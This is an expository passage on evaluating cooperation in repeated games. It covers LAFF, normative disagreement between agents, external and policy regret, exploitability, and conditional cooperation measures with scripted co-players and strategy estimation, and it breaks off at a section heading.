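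The egalitarian and bully payoffs are benchmarks only if the agent can enforce them. Suppose the agent can punish a deviation for K rounds by holding the co-player to its security value. If u is the co-player's average payoff under the agreement, s its security value and r the most it can gain by deviating once, the condition is

K × u ≥ K × s + r + ε,

where ε is a small positive safety margin. For mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, u is 3, s is 1 and r is 2. One round of punishment costs the deviator 2 points, which only cancels its gain, so the agent needs at least two rounds. In Chicken, a player who breaks the turn-taking pattern loses at least 0.25 immediately (r = −0.25), so no punishment is necessary.

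Under the same condition, a bully that can punish for ten rounds in the prisoner's dilemma can defect in almost 60 per cent of rounds against a partner that always cooperates, and the partner still does better by putting up with it. The bully then averages about 4.2 points per round and its partner 1.2. LAFF's benchmark against an undemanding follower thus requires exploitation, so an evaluator who values restraint shouldn't adopt the whole scheme unchanged.

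LAFF doesn't know which type it is facing. It therefore tries its experts in order, starting with those that could earn the most:

1. Learn a best response, aiming for the bully value.
2. Propose the bully solution and punish deviations.
3. Learn a best response again, now aiming for the egalitarian payoff.
4. Propose the egalitarian solution and punish deviations.
5. Learn once more, aiming for the security value.
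6. Play the safe strategy.

It moves to the next expert when its average falls below the target by more than an allowance, which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

On its own, this sequence would end in submission, as S++ does, so LAFF also checks for exploitation. If it is learning a best response and its average payoff is too far below a fairness threshold, it switches to enforcing the egalitarian solution. If it is playing safe and its co-player earns more than a fair share, it makes the same switch for the rest of the game. Against the committed player in Chicken, LAFF ends up insisting on taking turns. It averages 0.125 per round, half of what it would get by giving in, and the committed player averages 0.5.

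### Non-exploitability as a lack of incentive

DiGiovanni and Tewari call an algorithm non-exploitable if, roughly, a co-player that offers it less than a fair payoff can't average more than its own fair share in the long run. This definition limits only what the exploiter earns, so a non-exploitable algorithm may itself earn very little. In Chicken, an agent that insists on taking turns is non-exploitable, whereas one that always yields is exploitable because a bully averages 1 against it, which is more than the bully's fair share.

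The exact definition applies only to co-players with bounded memory that meet two conditions. The agent's best response to these co-players must earn less than the fairness threshold by some margin, and the co-players must earn more than their fair share against the agent's safe strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, the safe strategy is to defect, so no co-player meets the second condition, and even ALLC counts as non-exploitable under the exact definition. For that game, an evaluator should drop the second condition and check whether exploiters average more than 3 points, a test that ALLC fails and TFT passes.

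Being non-exploitable limits what the theorem about LAFF can guarantee. LAFF's shortfall per round shrinks towards zero for each type of co-player in the table, but halving it takes about eight times as many rounds. The theorem also excludes bounded-memory players that offer too little and adversarial players that do too well against the safe strategy. LAFF isn't guaranteed to play a best response to these players because it might have to punish them. Non-exploitability itself is guaranteed only in games with an enforceable egalitarian solution.

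The researchers tested LAFF in a tournament of eight algorithms over 11 games, with payoffs between 0 and 1 and 50 trials of each pairing. In the first player's seat, the Bully algorithm averaged 0.86 against S++, so a player facing S++ would have earned more by bullying than by also using S++, which averaged 0.75. Against LAFF, Bully averaged only 0.61, less than the 0.77 the player would have earned by also using LAFF. However, LAFF itself averaged only 0.49 in those matches against Bully, while S++ averaged 0.61.

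If people choose which algorithm to use, two users of LAFF are in equilibrium, because neither could earn more by switching to another entrant. A user of Bully and a user of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm that submits to Bully, are also in equilibrium. When the researchers simulated a population in which successful algorithms spread, LAFF on average took over the whole population. S++ had also come first in a similar simulation by Crandall and colleagues, which included Bully but not LAFF. The result therefore depends on which algorithms take part.

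In three of the 11 games, LAFF's total shortfall kept growing steadily against co-players that, in theory, it should have learned to handle. DiGiovanni and Tewari suspect that its tests for switching experts were poorly tuned or that 200,000 rounds were too few. They also concede that LAFF punishes some players who gain nothing from being unfair, and that its fixed idea of fairness could prevent it from cooperating with an agent that has a different but reasonable one.

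### When agents disagree about what is fair

That last problem is the subject of work by Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. They represent an idea of fairness by a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes by how good they are for the players together. In one of their games, two players each choose between a Bach and a Stravinsky concert and earn nothing unless they choose the same one:

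| | Column chooses Bach | Column chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses Bach | 4 / 1 | 0 / 0 |
| Row chooses Stravinsky | 0 / 0 | 2 / 2 |

A utilitarian, who adds up the payoffs, prefers Bach because the total is 5 rather than 4. An egalitarian, who looks at the worse-off player, prefers Stravinsky. If the players choose by tossing a coin they can both see, their average payoffs are 3 and 1.5. This maximises the product of their average payoffs, a standard John Nash proposed.

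Two versions of the egalitarian solution can select different outcomes if they measure gains from different baselines. Stastny and colleagues measure gains from zero, the payoff when the players fail to coordinate, and select Stravinsky. LAFF's version measures them from the security values, which are 4/3 for the row player and 2/3 for the column player. Equal gains then require Bach in two rounds out of nine, which gives the row player an average payoff of about 2.44 and the column player about 1.78.

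No welfare function in their survey has all the properties one might want. The utilitarian and egalitarian functions depend on the units used for each player's payoffs. Nash's function doesn't, but it can leave a player worse off when the available payoffs improve. The Kalai–Smorodinsky function avoids both problems, but adding an option that nobody chooses can change which outcome it selects.

To see what happens when agents disagree, the researchers trained pairs of agents separately and then had agents from different pairs play each other, a setup they call cross-play. Two of the games, the prisoner's dilemma and a coin-collecting game, have one obvious form of cooperation. The other two, the concert game and an asymmetric coin game, have several. Some agents used a version of tit-for-tat for complex games, which pursues a given welfare function and punishes departures from it. Others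 learned by anticipating how their moves would change the other player's learning.

They scored each pair from 0 (failure to cooperate) to 1 (an outcome optimal under at least one of the experiment's welfare functions). In the games with one obvious form of cooperation, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a welfare function, and much worse if they didn't. Self-play would not have revealed this, because agents trained together had already settled on the same outcome.

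The failures could depend on which agent had which role. In the asymmetric coin game, a utilitarian agent and one that disliked inequality scored 0.12 together, but 0.92 when they swapped roles. The likely reason is that full cooperation in this game benefits one player more. If the disadvantaged player dislikes inequality, it sometimes takes a coin to reduce the gap, and the utilitarian agent mistakes this for defection and punishes it.

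Stastny and colleagues then gave some agents a set of acceptable welfare functions. If the co-player seems to be following another function in the set, the agent chooses again from the set instead of punishing. When one agent in the failing pair accepted both functions, the score rose from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it was. In the concert game, coordination failed only when the two agents had no acceptable function in common.

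But a flexible agent ends up following whichever function a stubborn partner insists on. If the row player accepts either concert and the column player accepts only Stravinsky, the row player gets 2 instead of 4. The score used in these experiments doesn't reflect that loss, because any outcome that is optimal under one of the functions receives full marks. It measures whether the agents reached a reasonable bargain, so an evaluator also needs each agent's payoff to see who gave way.

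The researchers argue that agents can't avoid this tradeoff between flexibility and exploitability, even if they can communicate. Suppose the row player's strategy is part of an equilibrium at Bach and the column player's is part of one at Stravinsky. The row player can't average more than 2, because otherwise a row player in the Stravinsky equilibrium would have a reason to switch to its strategy. For the same reason, the column player can't average more than 1. An agent that does better when the two players follow different standards must have left its equilibrium, and others can exploit that.

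Choosing how flexible to make an agent is a game of Chicken between the developers. If both build agents that insist on their own preferred concert, the agents get nothing. If only one does, that developer's agent gets its favourite outcome, so each developer would like to be the only one whose agent insists. If both build flexible agents that settle on each concert equally often, the agents' average payoffs are 3 and 1.5, ignoring the rounds lost before they agree.

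An evaluator can avoid much of this dispute by using symmetric games, such as the prisoner's dilemma and Chicken, in which the players could swap places without changing the game. An even split of the best joint outcome is optimal under every welfare function that treats the players alike, if they can take turns or use a shared coin toss. For asymmetric games, the evaluator should choose the welfare functions before the test and report the results under each of them, so that an agent with a different but defensible idea of fairness doesn't count as an exploiter.

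## How should a shortfall be counted when the co-player reacts?

To measure a shortfall, an evaluator has to work out what the agent would have earned by playing differently. This is simple against ALLD but harder against TFT, because a different move in one round would have changed TFT's move in the next. Researchers who study learning algorithms call such a shortfall regret. External regret is calculated as if the co-player's moves would have stayed the same, while policy regret accounts for how they would have changed, so an agent can have low regret by one measure and high regret by the other in the same match.

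### Two kinds of regret

Let u(a, b) be the agent's payoff when it chooses action a and the co-player chooses b, and let aₜ and bₜ be their actual choices in round t. External regret compares the agent's total with what the best single action would have earned against the moves that the co-player actually made:

external regret = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ).

For policy regret, let bₜ(a) be the move that the co-player would have made in round t if the agent had chosen a from the start:

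policy regret = maxₐ Σ u(a, bₜ(a)) − Σ u(aₜ, bₜ).

Suppose an agent cooperates with TFT for ten rounds and earns 30 points. TFT also cooperates in every round, and defecting against those ten cooperative moves would earn 50, so the agent's external regret is 20. But TFT would defect from the second round on against a constant defector, who would earn only 14. Constant cooperation is therefore the better of the two constant strategies, so the agent's policy regret is 0.

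TFT cooperates once with an agent that always defects, then defects nine times. Against that fixed sequence, always defecting earns 14 points and always cooperating earns 3, so the agent's external regret is 0. But TFT reacts to the agent's moves, and always cooperating with it would have earned 30 points, so the agent's policy regret is 30 − 14 = 16.

| Agent | Co-player | Agent's total | External regret | Policy regret |
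|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | TFT | 30 | 20 | 0 |
| ALLD | TFT | 14 | 0 | 16 |
| ALLC | ALLC | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| ALLD | ALLC | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| ALLC | ALLD | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| TFT | ALLD | 9 | 1 | 1 |

An agent that always cooperates has the same external regret with TFT as with ALLC, because the formula holds the co-player's moves fixed. It therefore treats a reciprocator as an unconditional cooperator whom the agent failed to exploit. Since defecting is strictly dominant, every cooperative move adds to the agent's external regret, and only an agent that never cooperates can have none.

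Policy regret corrects this for TFT but still penalises an agent for not exploiting ALLC, so it can't replace a test of restraint. It also shares the best-response value's weakness in Chicken, where an agent that always yields to a committed bully has no policy regret.

### How much does the co-player remember?

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced the term policy regret. They object that external regret describes an impossible situation, in which the co-player reacts to the agent's real moves while the agent secretly plays others. An algorithm can also reduce its external regret without playing well, by making the alternatives look worse. For example, ALLD provokes TFT into defecting, and from then on cooperation would have earned nothing against TFT's recorded moves.

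No algorithm can keep its policy regret low against every possible co-player. Arora and colleagues prove this with a co-player that reacts only to the agent's first move. The co-player picks an action that the agent sometimes plays first. If the agent opens with that action, it gets the worst possible result in every later round, and otherwise it gets the best. The agent's later moves make no difference, so its external regret is zero, but its expected policy regret grows with every round.

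They therefore assume that the co-player has a limited memory. If that memory is m rounds, the agent's payoff in each round depends only on its current action and its previous m actions. TFT has a memory of 1 and tit-for-two-tats a memory of 2, but no finite memory is enough for grim trigger, because it defects forever after a single defection by the agent.

If the memory is limited, an ordinary learning algorithm can achieve low policy regret by holding each action for a block of rounds longer than m. It then learns from the average payoff of each block as if the block were a single round. Against TFT, the totals for a block of ten rounds are:

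| Previous block | Cooperate in this block | Defect in this block |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 30 | 14 |
| Defected | 27 | 10 |

Defecting earns more in any single round, but cooperating earns more over a whole block. Against TFT, even blocks of three rounds are long enough. After a cooperative block, cooperating earns 9 and defecting earns 7. After a block of defection, cooperating earns 6 and defecting earns 3.

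Learning in blocks is slower. For a standard algorithm that sees only its own payoffs, the bound on external regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, while the bound on policy regret grows with the number of rounds to the power of 2/3. Halving the bound on the average shortfall per round therefore takes about eight times as many rounds for policy regret, compared with four times as many for external regret. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) reports that later work showed no algorithm with this limited feedback can achieve a better rate in general.

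An evaluator must also decide which alternatives to allow. Arora and colleagues extend their method to alternatives that switch actions a limited number of times. With one switch, the best plan against TFT is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth, which earns 32 points. The constant cooperator's policy regret then rises from 0 to 2.

### When the two kinds of regret conflict

Against some opponents, an agent can't keep both kinds of regret low. In an example by Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, the agent's payoff in each round depends on its previous two actions. If they differed, it earns 0 whatever it does. If they were the same, it earns 0.5 by repeating that action and 1 by switching. An agent that always repeats the same action earns 0.5 per round, which is the best possible average. But switching would have earned 1 in any single round, so after 100 rounds the agent's external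 regret is about 50. An agent can lower its external regret only by earning almost nothing.

The conflict disappears if both players use learning algorithms that Arora, Dinitz and colleagues call stable, meaning that changing the last few rounds would hardly affect their next move. Several standard algorithms are stable, and they achieve low regret of both kinds when both players use such algorithms. TFT's next move depends entirely on the last round, so it is not stable, and this result doesn't cover reciprocators.

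When two stable algorithms with low external regret play the prisoner's dilemma, they end up defecting almost all the time. They also have low policy regret, because neither would have responded much if the other had cooperated. Low policy regret therefore shows that an agent did about as well as its co-player's strategy allowed, not that the two players cooperated.

### Repeated policy regret

Policy regret in its basic form compares the agent only with constant actions, although a conditional strategy might have done better. Mingyang Liu and colleagues propose a broader version, repeated policy regret, in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*. They hold the co-player's strategy fixed instead of its moves, and they compare the agent with strategies that can react to past play and change over time. If V is the expected total over the match, π the agent's strategy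 and τ the co-player's,

repeated policy regret = max_σ V(σ, τ) − V(π, τ),

where σ ranges over the permitted alternatives.

The first example is a match between two TFT players. It divides the usual payoffs by five, but the figures here are in the usual points. Each player's external regret grows by 2 per round and reaches 200 after 100 rounds. Each player's repeated policy regret never exceeds 2, however long the match, because defecting raises a player's total only in the last round. In any earlier round, cooperating loses the player 2 points at first but keeps the other player cooperating in the next round. That is worth 3 points if the player cooperates again and 4 if it defects, so the player gains 1 or 2 points overall.

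Low repeated policy regret is impossible without some restrictions, as Liu and colleagues show with two games:

- In a guessing game, the agent has to predict which side of a coin the co-player will show. A co-player that knows the agent's strategy can make it wrong at least half the time, but an alternative that changes freely could have guessed right every time. The alternatives must therefore change slowly. They must also have imperfect memories, because otherwise they could count the rounds and follow a prepared list of answers.
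- In a modified prisoner's dilemma, the co-player's first move commits it either to copy the agent's first action or to do the opposite. It repeats the resulting move for the rest of the match. If it knows the agent's strategy, it can make permanent defection at least as likely as permanent cooperation. Remembering one round is enough, because the co-player can read its own last move and repeat it.

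The second game shows that limiting how many rounds a co-player remembers is not enough, so Liu and colleagues also limit how strongly its behaviour can depend on the past. The form of this second limit differs across their three algorithms.

The first algorithm needs a routine for solving hard (non-convex) optimisation problems, which may be infeasible in practice. The second minimises a simpler quantity, the sum of what the agent could gain by changing its strategy in one round at a time. The third treats the last few rounds as the state of a larger game. It requires co-players to change their strategies slowly and to choose every action with at least some minimum probability.

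The guarantee for the second algorithm covers only co-players that barely react. With two players, the probability of an action after one history can be at most 8/7 of its probability after another, so the co-player's chance of cooperating can vary by at most about 7 percentage points. This is too little to make cooperation worthwhile at the usual payoffs, because defecting gains at least 1 point immediately and loses at most about a third of a point later. The guarantee for the third algorithm is more useful with reciprocators, because it covers a version of TFT that occasionally moves at random.

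The researchers tested the second algorithm in a stag hunt, in which two players earn 1 each if both hunt stag and 0.5 each if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the stag hunter earns 0.1 and the hare hunter 0.8. They ran 10,000 matches from random starting strategies, with 100,000 learning steps in each, and report that the players converged more often on hunting stag together. But a player whose partner hunts stag earns less by switching to hare, even in a single round. The experiment therefore shows that the algorithm can help players choose the better of two equilibria, but it doesn't test whether the algorithm can sustain cooperation when a player could gain by defecting.

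### Benchmarks that change action

A single fixed action can also be a weak standard when the co-player changes its behaviour during the match. Crippa, Gur and Light (2023), in *Equilibria in Repeated Games under No-Regret with Dynamic Benchmarks*, compare the agent with the best sequence of actions that changes no more than a set number of times. They illustrate this with two sellers who each choose a high or low price. The first seller's profits are:

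| | Rival's price high | Rival's price low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price high | 12 | 6 |
| Own price low | 10 | 7 |

If the rival charges the high price for the first third of the match and the low price afterwards, a seller who keeps either price throughout earns an average of 8 per round. A seller who switches once, at the right moment, averages about 8.67.

This benchmark still holds the co-player's moves fixed, so the best sequence in the prisoner's dilemma is constant defection, however many changes the evaluator allows. An agent that cooperates with TFT for ten rounds still has a regret of 20.

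Crippa and colleagues prove more generally that, as matches get longer, players who all meet this stricter standard can reach the same set of outcomes as players who all have low external regret. An outcome belongs to this set if no player could gain on average by committing to one action while the others behaved as before. For the two sellers, the set includes the outcome where both charge the high price, but in the prisoner's dilemma it contains only mutual defection.

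### Exploitability

Another common measure, exploitability, is the amount that a player could gain by switching to a best response while the others keep their strategies. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, it ranks the outcomes in the wrong order for a test of cooperation:

| Outcome | First player's possible gain | Second player's possible gain | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 | 4 |
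| Only the second defects | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An evaluator who minimised this number would prefer mutual defection.

Exploitability works much better in two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Suppose a rock-paper-scissors player chooses rock 40 per cent of the time and the other two moves 30 per cent each. An opponent who always plays paper wins 40 per cent of rounds and loses 30 per cent. If the loser of each round gives the winner 1 point, the opponent gains an average of 0.1 points per round from the first player. Choosing all three moves equally often reduces the opponent's possible average gain to zero and guarantees the player its security value.

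In the prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator loses more than the exploiter gains, so the exploiter's possible gain understates the harm to the cooperator. Zero exploitability also doesn't show that the players did well, since both might have earned more at another outcome.

In *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), Li, Schultz and colleagues mention poker as a game for which researchers design programs to minimise exploitability, and note that such programs typically don't scale to multi-agent settings. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (2024) shows that minimising policy regret includes, as a special case, the standard problem of learning a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games.

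An evaluator can avoid the bias against cooperation by calculating exploitability for strategies in the whole repeated game. If another round is likely enough, neither of two TFT players can gain by switching strategies, so their exploitability is zero. But it is also zero for two ALLD players, so the measure still can't distinguish cooperation from mutual defection.

### Finding out what the co-player would have done

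An evaluator can calculate external regret from the payoff table and a record of the match. Policy regret also requires knowing how the co-player would have reacted to moves the agent never made, which the record may not show. After ten rounds of mutual cooperation, an agent's policy regret is 0 if its co-player was TFT and 20 if it was ALLC, although the two records are identical.

If the co-player is a program, the evaluator can read its code or run fresh matches with a constant cooperator and a constant defector in the agent's place. If the program randomises, the evaluator needs many matches to estimate the average payoff of each alternative. The highest of several noisy averages tends to be too high by luck, which exaggerates the regret. The evaluator can avoid this by using one set of matches to choose the best alternative and another to measure its payoff.

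Fresh matches are less reliable if the co-player remembers earlier ones. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) assumes that the co-player's strategy in each match depends only on the agent's strategies in the most recent m matches, including the current one. The co-player's strategy therefore stops changing once the agent has used the same strategy m times in a row, so an evaluator can measure an alternative strategy by repeating it and discarding the first m − 1 matches. If the co-player is a person or a learning program with unlimited memory, repetition can't make it forget earlier matches, and the evaluator needs new co-players of the same type.

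### Partners that no algorithm can learn to cooperate with

Even a perfect measure of policy regret may set a target that an agent can't reach. Robert Loftin and Frans Oliehoek, in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, begin with a simple case. The agent chooses between two actions, and its partner has three:

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
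|---|---|---|---|
| Agent plays 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Agent plays 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

One partner plays 1 until the agent plays 2, and then plays 3 forever. Another plays 2 until the agent plays 1, and then plays 3 forever. The agent could average 2 with either partner, but whichever action it plays first permanently rules out that average with one of them. If it doesn't know which partner it has, the best average it can guarantee is 1.5, by tossing a coin to choose an action and then always playing that action.

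Forgiving partners can cause this problem too. Loftin and Oliehoek show this by restricting their main result to partners they call open-ended. If the agent commits permanently to one action, an open-ended partner eventually gives it the same average payoff whatever happened before, so every mistake is reversible.

There is no fixed limit on how long such partners take to respond. For example, a partner might choose the best response to the agent's average behaviour since the start of the match. If the agent plays 1 for a thousand rounds and then changes to 2, the partner takes about another thousand rounds to follow. Earlier algorithms can guarantee low regret with partners whose long-run response becomes visible within some fixed number of rounds, but many natural learning rules don't meet that condition.

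The theorem uses a coordination game with N actions, where N is at least three. The agent earns 1 if it matches its partner's action and 0 otherwise. For any learning algorithm, there is an open-ended partner with which the agent's long-run average falls short of the best constant action by at least

½ × [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where δ can be any sufficiently small positive number. With three actions, the bound is about 0.06. With ten it is 0.32, and it approaches 0.5 as the number of actions increases.

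The proof constructs different partners for two kinds of algorithm:

- If the agent eventually settles on one action, the partner moves at random until the agent has probably settled. Afterwards, it reliably matches only the action that the agent was least likely to choose. An agent that settled on anything else keeps seeing random moves and never finds out.
- If the agent never stops switching, the partner moves at random each time the agent tries a new action, for slightly longer than the agent is likely to persist. If the agent had waited, the partner would have matched it from then on.

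Some algorithms may do either, depending on chance. Combining the two arguments gives the weaker bound in the theorem.

The result is a worst case and depends on generous assumptions about the partner. The match never ends. The partner's strategy can be tailored to the agent's algorithm and need not serve the partner's own interests. For algorithms that may either settle or keep switching, there might be no program that can carry out the partner's strategy. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some practical algorithm could succeed with every open-ended partner that a computer can run.

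Loftin and Oliehoek suggest considering only partners that have a reason to adapt. In one version, the partner uses the simplest strategy that is a best response to what it expects from the agent. A partner that was certain the agent would always play 1 would then play 1 itself, because a threat to punish other moves would complicate its strategy without increasing its payoff. If it was unsure what the agent would do, it might still have a good reason to adapt. They leave developing an algorithm with guarantees for such partners to future work.

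## Which measures tell conditional cooperation from submission?

Any measure of payoff shortfall shows how much an agent lost but not which moves caused the loss. An agent may score badly because it kept cooperating with a defector, or because it defected against a partner who would have cooperated. To tell these apart, the evaluator has to look at each of the agent's moves and what the co-player did just before it.

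### Why the overall cooperation rate fails

Suppose half the panel is ALLC and half is ALLD, and each match lasts ten rounds. As shown earlier, TFT then cooperates about as often overall as an agent that tosses a coin before every move. The table adds a contrarian, which opens with defection and then does the opposite of the co-player's last move. It always defects against ALLC and cooperates with ALLD in nine of the ten rounds.

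| Agent | Overall cooperation | After the co-player cooperates | After the co-player defects | Difference | Points from one match of each kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TFT | 55% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 39 |
| Coin-tosser | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 45 |
| Contrarian | 45% | 0% | 100% | −1 | 51 |

TFT and the contrarian react in opposite ways, but their overall cooperation rates differ by only ten percentage points. Total scores don't identify the conditional cooperator either, because the contrarian earns 50 points against ALLC and so finishes first.

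The difference between the two conditional rates separates the three agents clearly, but it is 0 for both ALLC and ALLD. The evaluator should therefore publish the two rates themselves, which are both high for a submissive agent and both low for a constant defector.

### Conditioning on both players' moves

TFT and grim trigger have the same rates on this panel. To distinguish them, the evaluator has to consider the agent's own last move as well as the co-player's, which gives four possible outcomes of the previous round. The table shows how likely each strategy is to cooperate after each outcome.

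| Strategy | First move | Both cooperated | Only the co-player defected | Only the agent defected | Both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Generous TFT (q = 0.3) | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 |
| TFT | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALLD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Submission shows most directly in the cooperation rate after rounds in which only the co-player defected. The first move needs its own column because no round precedes it. It is also the only difference between TFT and suspicious TFT, which opens with defection. Each match, however long, provides only one first move.

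The main weakness of these rates is that some of the four outcomes may never occur. When TFT plays one match against ALLC and one against ALLD, nine of its moves follow mutual cooperation, eight follow mutual defection, and one follows a round in which only the co-player defected. TFT never defects against a cooperator on this panel, so the column that would separate it from grim trigger is empty. ALLD never cooperates, so the evaluator can't observe what it would do after mutual cooperation. The evaluator should leave empty cells blank, since a reader would take a zero for a refusal to cooperate, and should publish the number of observations behind each rate.

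One round of history may not be enough. Tit-for-two-tats cooperates with ALLD in the first two rounds and then defects for the rest of the match. It therefore cooperates once and defects once after rounds in which only the co-player defected. This 50 per cent cooperation rate looks random, although the strategy is deterministic.

The rates can also mislead when the co-player reacts to the agent. Suppose an agent decides before each match whether to cooperate in every round or defect in every round, and plays one ten-round match of each kind against TFT. It cooperates in nine of the ten rounds that follow a cooperative move by TFT, and in none of the eight that follow a defection. The difference is 0.9, almost as high as TFT's own, even though the agent never reacts to TFT's moves. The difference arises because TFT copies the agent, and the rates can't distinguish this from an agent that copies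 its co-player.

### Co-players that change course

A scripted co-player solves both problems. Its moves don't depend on the agent's moves, so any connection between the two must come from the agent. The script can also include situations that never arise with ALLC or ALLD. Suppose the co-player cooperates in rounds 1 to 3, defects in rounds 4 to 6 and cooperates again in rounds 7 to 10.

The evaluator can then record a stopping time and a recovery time. The stopping time is the number of the co-player's defections that the agent answers with cooperation before it first defects. The recovery time is the number of rounds the agent takes to cooperate again after the co-player returns to cooperation. In the table, C stands for cooperation and D for defection.

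| Agent | Rounds 1–3 | Rounds 4–6 | Rounds 7–10 | Stopping time | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | CCC | CCC | CCCC | More than 3 | – |
| Tit-for-two-tats | CCC | CCD | DCCC | 2 | 1 |
| TFT | CCC | CDD | DCCC | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | CCC | CDC | DDDD | 1 | More than 4 |
| Grim trigger | CCC | CDD | DDDD | 1 | More than 4 |
| ALLD | DDD | DDD | DDDD | – | – |

ALLC's stopping time is "more than 3" because the co-player stopped defecting while ALLC was still cooperating. Averaging it with the other results as 3 would make the agent seem less submissive than it is. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends, and their solution works here too. The evaluator reports the share of matches in which the agent was still cooperating after one defection, after two, and so on.

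An agent can also stop cooperating and then start again. Win-stay, lose-shift defects in round 5 but cooperates in round 6, so the co-player exploits it twice even though its stopping time is 1. Generous TFT usually defects at once, but over ten rounds against ALLD it still cooperates 3.7 times on average. The total number of exploited rounds should therefore be reported with the stopping time.

Recovery depends on how many times the scripted co-player defects. If the co-player defected in two rounds instead of three, win-stay, lose-shift would resume cooperating in the same round as the co-player. After three defections, the agent defects when the co-player resumes cooperating, and it keeps exploiting the co-player until the match ends. An evaluator who tried only one length would see either perfect forgiveness or none, so the number of defections should vary.

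The evaluator also needs a control match. An agent that cooperates for four rounds and then defects unconditionally produces the same record against this script as grim trigger does. A match against ALLC distinguishes them, because grim trigger cooperates throughout, while the other agent still defects from round 5 on.

Defecting in every round earns the most against a partner that plays a fixed script, so the evaluator should score the agent's moves in these matches and ignore its points. A capable agent may also notice that the scripted partner never reacts and begin to exploit it, which would be less likely with a real reciprocator. Short matches make the script harder to detect.

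### Unprovoked defection

A defection is unprovoked if the co-player has not defected first. Unprovoked defections are simple to count for ALLD and TFT, but for grim trigger the count depends on how long a defection by the co-player justifies retaliation. Against the script above, grim trigger defects in each of the last four rounds, after the co-player has returned to cooperating. None of these defections is unprovoked if retaliation is justified for the rest of the match, but the last three are if it is justified only in the next round. TFT has no unprovoked defections under either definition. The evaluator can report both counts.

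If a co-player defects from the first round, no defection by the agent after its opening move can count as unprovoked. Measuring unprovoked defection therefore requires partners that cooperate for a while. The measure also doesn't show why the agent defected. It may have been greedy, made a mistake or guessed that the match was about to end.

### Inferring strategies from moves

Economists often also estimate which complete strategies people are using. Dal Bó and Fréchette introduced the standard method, strategy frequency estimation, in 2011, and it produced the strategy shares mentioned at the start. The researcher lists candidate strategies and works out what each would have done in every round, given the history up to that point. Comparing these predictions with the actual choices gives the likelihood that each strategy produced them, as *Strategy Estimation in R* (2020) explains.

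In the simplest version, everyone follows one strategy but makes the wrong move with probability ε (epsilon). If m of a player's n choices differ from a strategy's predictions, the likelihood is

(1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵐ × εᵐ.

The researcher then finds the population shares and the error rate that make all the records together as likely as possible.

Suppose a player responds to the scripted co-player exactly as TFT would in all ten rounds, and the error rate is 5 per cent. The likelihood of this record under TFT is 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.6. Tit-for-two-tats would have made a different move in one round, so the record is 19 times less likely under that strategy. Grim trigger and ALLC would each have differed in three rounds, so the record is about 6,900 times less likely under either of them. But if TFT isn't on the list of candidate strategies, the record is attributed to tit-for-two-tats, and the evaluator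 wrongly concludes that the player retaliates only after two consecutive defections, when it retaliates after one.

This has happened with real data. Romero and Rosokha (2023), in *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, describe two analyses of the same experimental condition. Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber estimated that 55 per cent of subjects used TFT. Breitmoser used different candidate strategies and estimated that 90 per cent used a randomising strategy called Semi-Grim. As Breitmoser defines it, a Semi-Grim player is most likely to cooperate after mutual cooperation, is least likely to after mutual defection, and cooperates with the same intermediate probability whichever player defected alone.

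Romero and Rosokha tested the method by having 124 participants write down their strategies. Each participant set a probability of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round, and a computer then played accordingly. Each probability could take 101 values, which allows about 10.5 billion strategies. Even so, roughly 30 per cent of participants built tit-for-tat, grim trigger or always defect exactly, and another 25 per cent came close. Most strategies involved some randomness, though the randomness declined as the experiment went on.

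When Romero and Rosokha applied the estimation method to the resulting choices with Breitmoser's list of candidates, Semi-Grim came out as one of the most popular strategies, even though no participant had built it. This is probably because many participants used a blurred version of TFT. Like Semi-Grim, blurred TFT randomises after one player has defected, but it is more likely to cooperate if it was the one that defected. When the list contained only strategies that never randomise, the method counted the blurred versions of TFT, grim trigger and ALLD as the pure ones.

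The usual method also assumes that everyone has the same error rate, so it may mistake a careless user of one strategy for a careful user of another. *Heterogeneous trembles and model selection in the strategy frequency estimation method* (Bland, 2025) extends the method to let error rates differ between people. Romero and Rosokha (2017) studied longer matches and found that cooperation fell during the match because of rules based on more than one past round. They warned that the usual method can overlook such rules.

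Reading the records by eye instead can mislead an evaluator. In *Observing the Strategies Subjects Identify from Choice Data*, researchers asked people to work out strategies from records of play. When several strategies fitted equally well, people tended to infer one that punishes defection. An evaluator who reads friendly matches may therefore credit an agent with a willingness to retaliate that it has never shown.

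Asking for the strategy directly, as Romero and Rosokha did, also covers histories that never occur in play. An evaluator can do something similar with a program by starting it mid-match with a prepared history. The answers may differ from what the agent would do if it reached that point itself, so some are worth checking in full matches.

### A robot that never forgives

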